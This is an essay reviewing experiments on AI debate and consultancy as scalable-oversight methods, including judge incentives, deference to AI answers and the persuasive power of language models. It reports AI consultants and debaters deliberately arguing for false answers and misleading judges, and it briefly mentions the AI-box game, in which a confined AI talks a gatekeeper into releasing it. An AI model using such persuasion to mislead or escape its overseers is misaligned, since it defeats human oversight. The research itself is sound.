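Using judges from outside the research team avoids much of the problem. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions from the same collection of stories but hired 30 judges through a company that supplies data workers. Language models wrote all the arguments, so no researcher could play a dishonest consultant. The judges reached the right answer in 88 percent of debates and 78 percent of consultancies.

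Khan and colleagues tested an interactive version, in which the judge could question the experts between rounds, and a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript and then chose an answer. Debate's lead was barely significant in the interactive version (p = 0.048), and the evidence for debate was much stronger in the static version (p = 0.001). A judge in the static version can't ask one side harder questions or request another round. Debates and consultancies also had the same number of rounds and the same 900-word limit, so extra effort by the judge could matter mainly through careful reading.

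Before the main test, the researchers cut the 30 judges to 21 based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They didn't select judges by how often they matched the answer key, because people overseeing a real AI system wouldn't have those answers. The method probably still favored accurate judges, since people who find the right answer tend to agree. The 88 percent figure therefore describes a selected group. The selection is less of a problem for the 10-point gap between debates and consultancies, because the same 21 people judged both.

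Researchers who hire judges for an experiment still have hopes for its outcome. Khan and colleagues spent five weeks on seven smaller trials in which they changed prompts, models and word limits. They wrote that the final test was meant to get statistically significant results with their best models. They also labeled the causes of judges' mistakes themselves, and found much the same pattern as the NYU team. However, they used one trial to check whether debate was winning only because its transcripts were longer, and debate outperformed consultancy in every trial that compared them.

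The gap was 10 points in both experiments, though the exact match is probably a coincidence, since the debaters, judges and rules all differed. More importantly, debate can beat consultancy when the judges have no part in the research. With AI debaters, there was also a gap when outsiders judged but none when the NYU judges did, probably because Khan and colleagues used a newer model and selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Later debate experiments, including the one by Carro and colleagues, have also used outside judges.

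Valentine, one of the researchers behind the experiment with hired judges, reported in an online comment that his team had given the NYU transcripts to a GPT-4 judge. It too was more accurate with debates than with consultancies, and it agreed with the human judges much more often on debates. He gave no figures, and the result isn't in the paper. A language model has no career invested in debate, so the human judges' extra care in reading can't be the whole explanation for the gap. But the transcripts still contain the questions those judges asked and the lies the consultants told, and if allegiance affected either, the effect would carry over to GPT-4's judgments.

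## Paying judges to be right

The judges at NYU competed for the highest average score. Each session's score was log₂ of the final probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Suppose a judge continues for one extra round and stops at 80 percent for A. If A is correct, the score is log₂(0.8) − 0.05, or −0.37. If B is correct, the judge gave the correct answer only 20 percent, and the score is log₂(0.2) − 0.05, or −2.37.

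A judge who is 80 percent sure, and right to be that sure, can expect a score of about −0.77. Each additional round takes 0.05 points off the score, so it is worthwhile only if it is likely to reduce the judge's uncertainty by more than that. Above about 99.4 percent confidence, even a round that settled the question would lower the judge's expected score. Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the debates judged wrongly, the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or right after switching answers. The penalty may have encouraged this, though 0.05 is very little compared with the two-point difference in score between a right and a wrong verdict at 80 percent confidence.

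These points had no monetary value. The judges were paid by the hour, so an extra round lowered their score and, if anything, raised their earnings. Their only reward for accuracy was a place on the leaderboard. Pride in their ranking may well motivate competitive debaters more than a few dollars would, but nobody knows how much it mattered to them, so it is unclear how large a stake in the outcome it could have outweighed.

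A leaderboard also gives judges a slightly different goal from a proper scoring rule. A judge who only wants to finish first can gain by exaggerating their confidence, because being right puts them ahead of more cautious judges, while being wrong only loses them a first place they probably wouldn't have won anyway. Averaging over many debates weakens this incentive. The NYU judges' probabilities were fairly accurate overall but too high when they were nearly certain, which is consistent with either this incentive or ordinary overconfidence.

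### Paying partisans

The best evidence that money can outweigh a stake comes from political surveys. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the US deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Both statements are false, and each favors the party of the people more likely to make it. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered some respondents small payments for correct answers to questions like these. The gap between the parties shrank by more than half, and by about 80 percent when the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know."

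Paying people only for correct answers doesn't discourage partisan guesses, because someone who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing in their party's favor. If "don't know" also earns a payment, they give up that payment by guessing.

*You Cannot Be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) found the same pattern in people's answers to questions about the state of the economy. Paying people for correct answers reduced the differences between the parties, and so did an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. Many people had apparently used their answers to show which party they supported.

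In the earlier payment model, this is misreporting, which paying for accuracy penalizes. But a paid respondent is trying to match the answer key, which may not be what they believe. A voter who distrusts official statistics may still give the official figure to earn a dollar. Some of the gap that disappeared with payment could therefore be disagreement that people stopped expressing because it didn't pay.

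Payment can also distort reports by itself. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) studied a popular rule in which a person's reported probability, r, sets their chance of winning a fixed prize at 1 − (outcome − r)², the same formula as in the payment model. In theory, people do best by reporting what they believe, even if they dislike risk. But participants who received exact information about the incentives misreported more often than those who didn't, and their false reports leaned toward 50 percent.

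The odds of winning the prize may explain why. Someone who is 80 percent sure and says so has a 96 percent chance of winning if they are right and a 36 percent chance if they are wrong. If they say 50 percent, the chance is 75 percent either way. Honesty is the better choice because it gives them an 84 percent chance overall, but saying 50 percent looks safer.

The NYU software showed judges a bar graph of the score they would get if each answer were correct, which is the kind of detail that backfired here. The NYU scoring rule was different and had no prize attached, so the judges may not have reacted the same way. If they did lean toward 50 percent, average probabilities for debate and consultancy would move closer together, but the number of correct verdicts would hardly change, because a judge who lowers 80 percent to 65 still picks the same answer.

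### A £6 bonus for good questions

Recchia and colleagues tested financial incentives in an oversight task. In the first of their two experiments, 192 people recruited online answered a two-choice question in each of four subjects: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability that an answer was correct, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then gave a new estimate. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always.

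The experiment had a two-by-two design. Half the participants read arguments the model had written for both answers before they talked to it, and half didn't. Separately, the researchers told half of all participants about a possible £6 bonus, on top of the £18.16 everyone received for a little over an hour's work.

Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference to how often people were right, how much probability they gave to the correct answer, or how far they moved toward the model's answer. Overall, participants improved from 55 percent correct before the conversation to 71 percent after it. This was still significantly worse than the model's 75 percent, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Those who knew about the bonus also did significantly worse than the model.

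The £6 bonus didn't reward participants for answering accurately, so this result doesn't show that accuracy pay fails. The researchers planned to show each participant's conversation to GPT-3.5 a month or two later, tell it to imitate that person's way of questioning, and give it 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75 percent. Participants would get the bonus if the imitation raised the model's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. The bonus therefore didn't depend directly on how many of their own four questions they answered correctly. Nobody won it, as the best imitation reached 84.9 percent, 0.1 percentage points below the threshold.

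The comparison group also had a reason to try hard. The researchers promised everyone whose strategy passed the test a place in a pool of "super-contributors" whom they hoped to invite to more exclusive studies, so the two groups differed only in whether they had heard about the £6. Each group gave only about 384 answers, so the experiment would probably have missed a true gain of 5 points. The result shows that a small, remote and uncertain bonus for good questioning didn't do much. It doesn't show what paying for each correct verdict would do. The version that Recchia and colleagues published at a 2026 conference treats the experiment as preliminary work and doesn't mention the bonus.

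### Fifteen dollars for a correct answer

In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid for correct verdicts, but only some of the time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, the freelancers gave a first probability, read GPT-4's answer, and adjusted the probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time, and the freelancers knew that they were usually but not always right. A randomly chosen half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's list of questions they might research to check its answer.

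The researchers ran the experiment in two waves and became unhappy with the incentives during the first. The 67 participants in the first wave earned $17.50 per question, plus $100 if they explained their reasoning. The 39 in the second wave earned the same $17.50 per question, plus $20 for reading the instructions. They could also earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. Someone who got three-quarters of those right would have made about $500 extra, a large reward for this kind of research.

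| Final accuracy | Without research questions | With research questions |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, no pay for accuracy | 74% | 72% |
| Second wave, $15 per correct answer | 74% | 75% |

In the first wave, the people with research questions did significantly worse than the others. In the second wave the disadvantage disappeared. It is tempting to credit the bonus, since people paid for right answers might ignore unhelpful suggestions. (Experts later judged that only 39 percent of the suggested questions, on the items GPT-4 got wrong, were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.)

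But the researchers didn't assign people to waves at random, and the bonus wasn't the only change. First-wave participants who finished early had to spend the rest of their 20 minutes checking claims in the AI's answer, while those in the second wave could stop. The researchers also gave the second wave more time, made the written explanations compulsory and changed when the timer started. The second wave was smaller too, so a real disadvantage would have been harder to detect. Any of these differences could explain the change in results.

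The column without research questions is more informative about pay. Accuracy was 74 percent in both waves, and scores varied so little from person to person that a gain of more than about 3 points would probably have shown up. But the two waves had different people and different instructions. If the second group was weaker, or if letting people stop early made them careless, the bonus could have helped without raising the second wave's accuracy above the first's. Recchia and colleagues could have settled this by offering the $15 to a random half of each wave.

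In the second wave, $15 a question was not enough to make these judges more accurate than the AI they were checking. The money also didn't stop their web searches from misleading them. In both waves, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that they had leaned toward the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct."

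Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50 and 58 percent. Ten people are too few to give a reliable average, but their results show that a person with a search engine could find many of the answers that GPT-4 got wrong.

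### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

An earlier experiment went much better without paying for accuracy. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ten people hired through a data-labeling company answered hard questions with and without help from an AI model built by Anthropic. They earned at least $20 an hour with no bonus for correct answers, though the researchers thought everyone made a serious effort. Five of them worked on MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from high school to professional level. The other five had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

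On the exam questions, participants scored 57 percent alone and 75 percent with the model's help. The model scored 57 percent with direct questions and 66 percent with the best prompting. On the stories, participants scored 49 percent alone and 77 percent with help, while the model scored 59 percent, or 67 percent with better prompting. These figures exclude one person from each group because both did so well alone that they had little to learn from the model. People working with the model did better than either did alone, and participants credited careful questioning, such as asking about each possible answer in a new conversation.

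Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found a different pattern. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among people who sent no messages. The difference was larger in an unpublished repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8 messages. On the story questions, the number of messages made no difference in either dataset.

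Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the exam questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. The message counts don't prove this, because harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people used. But a rough calculation shows how well this strategy could work.

Each exam question had four possible answers. If participants knew 43 percent of the answers and guessed at random on the rest, they would score 57 percent, which is what they scored alone. If they instead copied the model on the questions they didn't know, and it was right on 57 percent of those, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75 percent, which is what they scored with its help. The close match is partly luck, since people partly know some answers and the model probably did worse on the questions that people found hard. Still, the whole improvement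 could have happened without anyone noticing a mistake by the model. The same calculation for the stories gives 72 percent, 5 points less than participants scored, so they may have done some checking there.

The strategy works when people know things that the model doesn't. As models learn more, those cases become rarer, and what remains is deference.

Paying judges for accuracy makes deferring to the AI more attractive. Suppose a judge who knows nothing about the subject earns $15 for each correct verdict and is checking an AI that is right 75 percent of the time. Agreeing with the AI every time earns an average of $11.25 per question. If the judge does some research that points to the correct answer 60 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the AI's, then out of 100 questions the research will contradict the AI on 30 that the AI got right and 15 that it got wrong. The AI is right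 twice as often as the research when they disagree, so the judge earns more by ignoring the research and agreeing with the AI.

On these assumptions, overruling the AI raises the judge's expected bonus only if the judge's own research is more reliable than the AI. A judge whose research is 90 percent reliable should still approve everything from an AI that is right 95 percent of the time. Current models would answer far more of these questions correctly than GPT-4 did in 2023, so the same bonus would now give a layperson even less reason to disagree.

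A proper scoring rule loses less information than a flat bonus. In the example, the judge should report 82 percent for the AI's answer when the research agrees with it and 67 percent when it doesn't. Both reports favor the AI, so the flat $15 bonus gives the judge no reason to tell the two cases apart. Under the scoring rule, the lower report shows which answers deserve a second look.

A proper scoring rule can still give better scores to the group that defers more to the model. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who read the model's arguments for both answers moved less toward its original answer than those who hadn't read them. They were also right more often on the questions the model had got wrong, which is what an overseer is for. But their Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a reported probability and the truth, were significantly worse.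 The other group had trusted the model more, and the model was right three times out of four. If the researchers had paid by Brier score, they would have paid more to the group that was worse at spotting the model's errors.

Researchers could pay judges extra for catching mistakes. If a correct rejection of the AI's answer earned $45 and a correct approval $15, the judge in the example would earn the most by following the research. That judge would catch 15 of the AI's 25 mistakes but also reject 30 of its 75 correct answers, and overall accuracy would fall from 75 to 60 percent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a mistake than to reject a correct answer.

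Consultancy and debate avoid the problem because each expert is right only half the time, but this makes the experts far less trustworthy than the systems people use. Recchia and colleagues recommend also testing oversight methods against open consultancy, to see whether they work better than simply deferring to the expert.

### Paying the people being persuaded

Persuasion researchers can also pay participants for accuracy if they ask questions with correct answers instead of asking for opinions. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten questions, including trivia and forecasts, each with two possible answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The persuader argued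 for the correct answer on a random selection of the questions and for the wrong answer on the rest. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

Paying quiz takers for correct answers measures persuasion more reliably than a slider does. A quiz taker who has come to believe the persuader's answer loses money, on average, by pretending otherwise. Payment also removes the reason to defer to the persuader, because someone who always followed the persuader would be right about half the time, while people working alone were right 70 percent of the time.

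Paying the judges didn't stop them from being misled. The revised paper, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), reports that accuracy fell to 55 percent when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62 percent when a person did. When the persuader argued for the correct answer, accuracy rose to 82 percent with Claude and 78 percent with a person. Averaged over both kinds of question, people who talked with Claude got about 69 percent right, almost the same as people who talked to nobody, because the gains from true arguments and the losses from false ones nearly canceled out. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, found that false arguments lowered accuracy by a similar amount, from 75 percent to 58.

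All the quiz takers could earn money for being right, so the experiment can't show how much the payment helped. Without it, the false arguments might have misled them more often. But they were still misled with money at stake, so a lack of stakes can't be the only reason people fall for false arguments in these experiments.

Quiz takers did become warier of Claude, whose influence fell by about one percentage point with each question, mostly because people grew more resistant to its false arguments. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 percent confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, the rate at which they went along with Claude dropped from 73 to 61 percent. This drop may only reflect that some people are more resistant in general, but the same experience with a human persuader made no difference, which suggests that quiz takers had learned something about Claude.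 Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to learn this, but a ten-question quiz leaves them little time to benefit from it.

A debate should make such learning less necessary, because a second debater is there to attack the false argument. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), judges' verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points toward the side whose presentation the researchers had altered, even when the judges were offered a bonus for accuracy.

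## Judges with strong prior beliefs

Paying judges for accuracy does little to weaken a conviction they already hold, because they expect to earn the money by acting on it. Suppose two judges are each 90 percent sure that face masks don't slow the spread of COVID-19. One read an article that said so. The other has argued the point with relatives for years and has friends who mostly agree. Both judges start a debate with the same prior belief, but only the second has a stake in keeping it, because giving it up would be painful.

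A debate with better evidence should correct the verdicts of judges who are merely misinformed, but judges who are protecting something may only find more to dispute.

### Beliefs that mark a group

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people tend to reason toward conclusions that keep them in good standing with their own group. He calls this identity-protective cognition, and intelligent people can do it too. One voter's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on gun laws, so being wrong about it does the voter almost no harm, but disagreeing with all their friends about it could do them a lot. This corresponds to a tiny K and a larger S in the earlier payment model.

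In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of invented results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. These data count against the cream, because 75 percent of the people who used it improved, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't. But the cream can look effective because the largest number in the table is the number of users who got better. People who were good with numbers found the right answer more often, whatever their politics.

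Other participants saw the same kind of table, relabelled to show whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. These participants did better when the right answer suited their politics. The gap between left and right was widest among those who were best with numbers, as if they were using their skill to defend their side.

### The same pattern from honest judges

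Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand objected in 2020 that experiments like this one can't separate the effects of group loyalty and prior belief. Liberals and conservatives belong to different groups, but they also believe different things about guns, and even an honest person's prior beliefs affect how they evaluate new evidence.

Suppose a study concludes that masks don't work. Before seeing the result, two readers agree that the study has a 50 percent chance of being sound, in which case its answer is right, and a 50 percent chance of being worthless, in which case its answer is a coin toss. The first reader is 90 percent sure that masks work, and the second is only 10 percent sure. If q is a reader's probability that masks don't work, then

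probability that the study is sound, given its result = 0.5q / (0.5q + 0.25).

The first reader now gives the study a 17 percent chance of being sound, and their belief that masks work falls from 90 to 75 percent. The second gives the study a 64 percent chance of being sound, and their belief falls from 10 to about 4 percent. They judge the study very differently depending on whether they already agreed with its conclusion, though neither has made a mistake or has a stake in the answer.

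The handgun result has a similar explanation. People check their work when an answer surprises them. Someone who believes that gun bans reduce crime will look again at a table that seems to show the opposite, but not at one that seems to confirm it. Checking only helps people who can do the arithmetic, so the gap would be widest among the most numerate even if nobody cared what their friends thought.

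One way to separate the explanations is to compare people who hold the same prior belief but belong to different groups. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand did this statistically in three studies, reported in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021). Political identity still affected people's reasoning after the researchers accounted for prior factual beliefs, but it didn't affect sophisticated thinkers more than others. Sophistication instead seemed to strengthen the effect of prior beliefs. The results therefore partly support both explanations, although a crude measure of prior belief would make some of its effect look like an effect of identity.

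A researcher could also ask judges in advance how far each possible result would move them. The first reader above should predict a fall to 75 percent confidence if the study goes against masks. If the reader's confidence then falls only to 88 percent, the prior belief can't explain the 13-point gap, because the prediction already included it. People predict their own reactions badly, but an honest person's errors should be about as large for welcome results as for unwelcome ones.

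### COVID-19 skeptics

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges who already held strong beliefs. They surveyed 650 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, about the origin of COVID-19, the safety and effectiveness of vaccines, and masks. They then chose 34 respondents with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

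The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and answered again. Judges could question the AI between rounds but couldn't look at its sources. The researchers had given the AI both reliable articles and misinformation, so the side arguing for a falsehood also had sources to cite.

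| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about the same amount for both groups, 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for skeptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate, so debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics. The paper's summary describes these leads as improvements and says that debate helped mainstream judges most. The 4.7-point lead isn't statistically significant, and neither is the difference between the two groups' leads.

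In the consultancy sessions, skeptics corrected their mistakes almost as often as mainstream judges did and were less likely to abandon a right answer. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, mainstream judges gave in 61 percent of the time and skeptics 39 percent. When the consultant was right and the judge had started out wrong, mainstream judges changed their answers 78 percent of the time and skeptics 72 percent. This doesn't look like skeptics defending their prior beliefs. The percentages are rough because each comes from between 40 and 76 sessions.

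The skeptics' first answers were only two to four points less accurate than those of mainstream judges. If distrust of vaccines and masks had determined these answers, the gap should have been much larger, unless the distrust helped on some claims as much as it hurt on others. Many of the claims had little to do with the dispute over COVID-19. For example, a skeptic has no obvious reason to care whether men produce more antibodies than women, or whether flying helped bats evolve protection from viruses.

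Judges' confidence in the particular claim mattered more. Debate corrected 62 percent of the wrong answers judges had given with low confidence, but only 33 percent of those given with high confidence. An honest judge with a firm prior should behave this way, and a judge attached to a belief would too.

The overall 10-point lead is also hard to interpret because the debate judges were a stronger group and had more practice. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of them back for the debates, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their first answers were barely more accurate than before, but thoughtfulness would mostly affect how they used the arguments.

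Consultancy left judges badly overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.335, compared with 0.231 after debates. Lower scores are better, and a judge who reported 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25.

The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of climate claims and reports a lead for debate of 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably about 4.

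### AI judges with borrowed beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge debates while playing the role of their human judges, based on each person's age, gender, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. These AI judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing and 77.3 percent when they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8 percent of the time.

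The personas made the model more accurate, but they did not make it closely match the human judges. In debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 66 percent of the time with personas and 68 percent without them. Even two judges who were right 78.5 and 70.1 percent of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would agree about 61 percent of the time. The result is a reason to try AI judges, but it is weak evidence of how a committed skeptic judges a debate, because a persona gives the model a skeptic's opinions without the skeptic's social ties.

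### Starting from a false belief

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people feel strongly about. They kept the responses of 507 participants, each of whom saw one debate or consultancy. Before it began, participants chose between a true and a false statement about a general topic, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half chose the false one.

The judges then answered a narrower question on the same topic. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research and gave up. The researchers wrote the wrong answers to fit the false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will doubt that anyone banned them.

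Among the 92 people who answered a question, read a debate on it and answered again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 who talked to a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The consultant still raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while the debate readers' average rose from 58 to 68.

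The debate group's starting accuracy of 41.3 percent was below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers, because many of the judges held a belief that pointed to the wrong one. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to about 50 percent, a rise of more than half the reported gain. The final 57.6 percent isn't clearly better than guessing. With 92 judges, guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50 percent about one time in six.

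Fortunately, we can check whether the judges were guessing by looking at who changed their minds. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Began wrong and switched | Began right and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In debates, judges who started out wrong switched answers three times as often as those who started out right. In consultancy, the two groups switched about equally often, as they would if they were guessing. The debate arguments therefore helped judges tell truth from falsehood. This is better evidence for debate than the 16-point gain, because it doesn't depend on how many judges started out right.

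The switching rates also help in comparing the two experiments. If the judges in the COVID-19 debates, who began at 63.2 percent, had switched at the rates in the first row of the table, they would have finished at 69.5 percent. They actually finished at 70.1 percent. The match is this close partly by luck, because the rates come from only 92 judges. But it shows that equally helpful debates can produce a gain of 16 points in one group and 7 in another, if the first group has more mistakes to correct.

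Accuracy improved most among people with the false general belief, from 20 to 44 percent, though the improvement isn't significant after correction. Less confident judges gained about four points more than confident ones. That difference isn't significant either, but it is in the same direction as the one among the COVID-19 judges.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They got 58.4 percent right, compared with 50.6 percent on their first question. A real improvement would mean that debate had weakened people's general belief, not just supplied one answer. But the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers didn't ask about the general belief again.

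### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also combined individual verdicts into panels, on the principle that unrelated mistakes partly cancel. They assembled 72 panels of three after the fact, from people who had read the same debate and voted independently. Majority voting raised the panels' accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Weighting votes by the judges' confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result for any group of human judges in the experiment.

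Judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges, so it makes sense to weight votes by confidence. But weighted voting reached the right answer in only two more panels out of 72 than a simple majority did, and its advantage was the same before the debate.

Voting helped much less when panel members shared a mistake. Weighted voting reached 86 percent on panels where most members held the true general belief and 44 percent where most held the false one.

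In another condition, small groups talked online for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, while a researcher posted scripted prompts to keep everyone involved. Discussion didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### When AI judges polarize

Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges. When the judges were assigned no beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Claude Sonnet 4 is an older Anthropic model than the one that wrote the arguments. A model that already answers most questions correctly has much less room to improve after a debate than to get worse.

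The researchers then wrote a true or false general belief into the models' instructions. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read the same debates on one question and answered a different question on the same topic, accuracy rose from 89 to 96 percent for copies with the true belief and fell from 15 to 6 percent for copies with the false belief.

When people polarize this way, it is often taken as proof that they are defending their identity. Here a language model did the same, though it had no group to disappoint. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model was instructed to answer authentically from its assigned viewpoint as well as to change its mind for good reasons, and staying in character may have worked somewhat like a stake. Not every model polarized. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4 to 20 percent correct with the false belief and also improved with the true one.

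Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude discussed a debate, a lone copy with the right answer switched its answer 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a lone copy with the wrong answer. Requiring the copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. In panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent.

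### Stake or prior?

Neither experiment on people separates a judge's stake in the outcome from their prior belief. Rahman and colleagues sorted judges by what they believed, not by what they would lose by changing their minds. One person may doubt vaccines because of a bad article and another because everyone at their church does, but both would be in the same group based on the survey. Carro and colleagues also sorted judges by belief, and they chose topics on which almost nobody has a reputation to protect.

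The switching rates from the low-stakes experiment predict a final accuracy of 68.8 percent for the COVID-19 skeptics, who reached 69.0 percent. If conviction had made them resist evidence, they should have gained less than predicted. This is only weak evidence that it did not, because the debaters, claims and judges all differed between the experiments, and most of the claims the skeptics judged probably did not bear on their identity.

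*Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* provides a hint in the other direction. In the experiment, a language model discussed people's own reservations about climate action with them. The strength of people's prior beliefs didn't change how well the conversation worked, but their party did. Republicans' reservations weakened substantially, though less than those of Democrats and Independents. Prior belief alone wouldn't produce that difference. But party membership comes with other things besides loyalty, such as trust in different sources. The experiment also relied on people's reports of their own views, and a loyal Republican might understate how much theirs had changed.

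Neither debate experiment included questions about how much judges would mind being wrong, whether their friends shared their view, or whether they would have to defend the verdict to anyone. Such questions would take a minute per judge and would let researchers compare judges who were equally confident in the same false claim, to see whether those with more to lose switched less often. Researchers could get stronger evidence by telling a random half of the judges that people who share their views will see their verdicts, telling the rest that nobody will, and giving both groups the same debate.

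## Judges who do not want to look gullible

Someone with no strong opinion about zoning, and no friends who care about it, may still dislike admitting that a chatbot changed their mind in ten minutes. The judge's stake here is their self-image, which, unlike a political conviction, isn't tied to one side of the question. A judge who wants to seem hard to fool has a reason to keep their answer after the conversation close to the one they gave before it, whatever that was.

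Other judges lean the opposite way. Those who think of themselves as open-minded may feel stubborn if they ignore a reasonable argument, so they move the slider a little to show that they listened. Some judges have more to lose, such as gatekeepers in the AI-box game, a role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk the gatekeeper into releasing it.

If the two kinds of judge balanced out, the average persuasive effect would still be correct, but comparisons between persuaders could be wrong. Suppose a human and an AI each actually shift judges' views by 10 points. If judges hide 3 points of the change when conceding to a person and only 1 when conceding to a machine, the AI will appear more persuasive, with a shift of 9 points to the human's 7.

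### Persuasion as something that happens to others

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison coined the term "third-person effect" for people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves. Paul, Salwen and Dupagne combined 32 studies of it in 2000. The average correlation between whom people were rating (themselves or others) and how much influence they perceived was 0.50, which is large for psychology. People can't all be less influenced than everyone else, so some of them must be wrong. But the gap doesn't show whether people underestimate the effect on themselves or overestimate the effect on others.

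Douglas and Sutton (2008), in *The Hidden Impact of Conspiracy Theories*, tested how accurately people judge changes in their own and others' views. One group of students rated how far they and their classmates agreed with statements about the death of Princess Diana. A second group read conspiracy theories about her death before giving the same ratings, and also estimated what they and their classmates would have said before the reading. Because both groups came from the same student population, the first group's answers showed roughly what the second group would have said before the reading. The students who read the theories estimated their classmates' change accurately but underestimated their own.

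Pride would explain this, but so would ordinary forgetting, since people who can't remember an old opinion may assume it resembled their current one. Either way, asking people afterwards whether something changed their minds is a bad idea, because they may remember their earlier opinion as closer to their present one than it was.

Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught students to distinguish advertisements with real experts from those with actors dressed up as experts. In their third experiment, they simply told some students that advertisements with fake experts could fool them. They had other students rate an advertisement featuring a fake stockbroker, then pointed to the students' answers and told them that if they had found it even somewhat convincing, they had been fooled. This treatment produced the most resistance to fake experts,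 because students can easily assume a general warning is about other people but can't easily do so with a rating they have just written down.

People tend to think that messages influence others more than themselves, but this third-person gap tends to shrink, and sometimes reverses, when being persuaded seems admirable, as with advertisements against drunk driving. Whether judges want to admit a change of mind therefore depends on how it would make them look. A participant who thinks the AI offered good evidence may be happy to report a change, while one who suspects a trick may hide it.

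### Agreeing in advance

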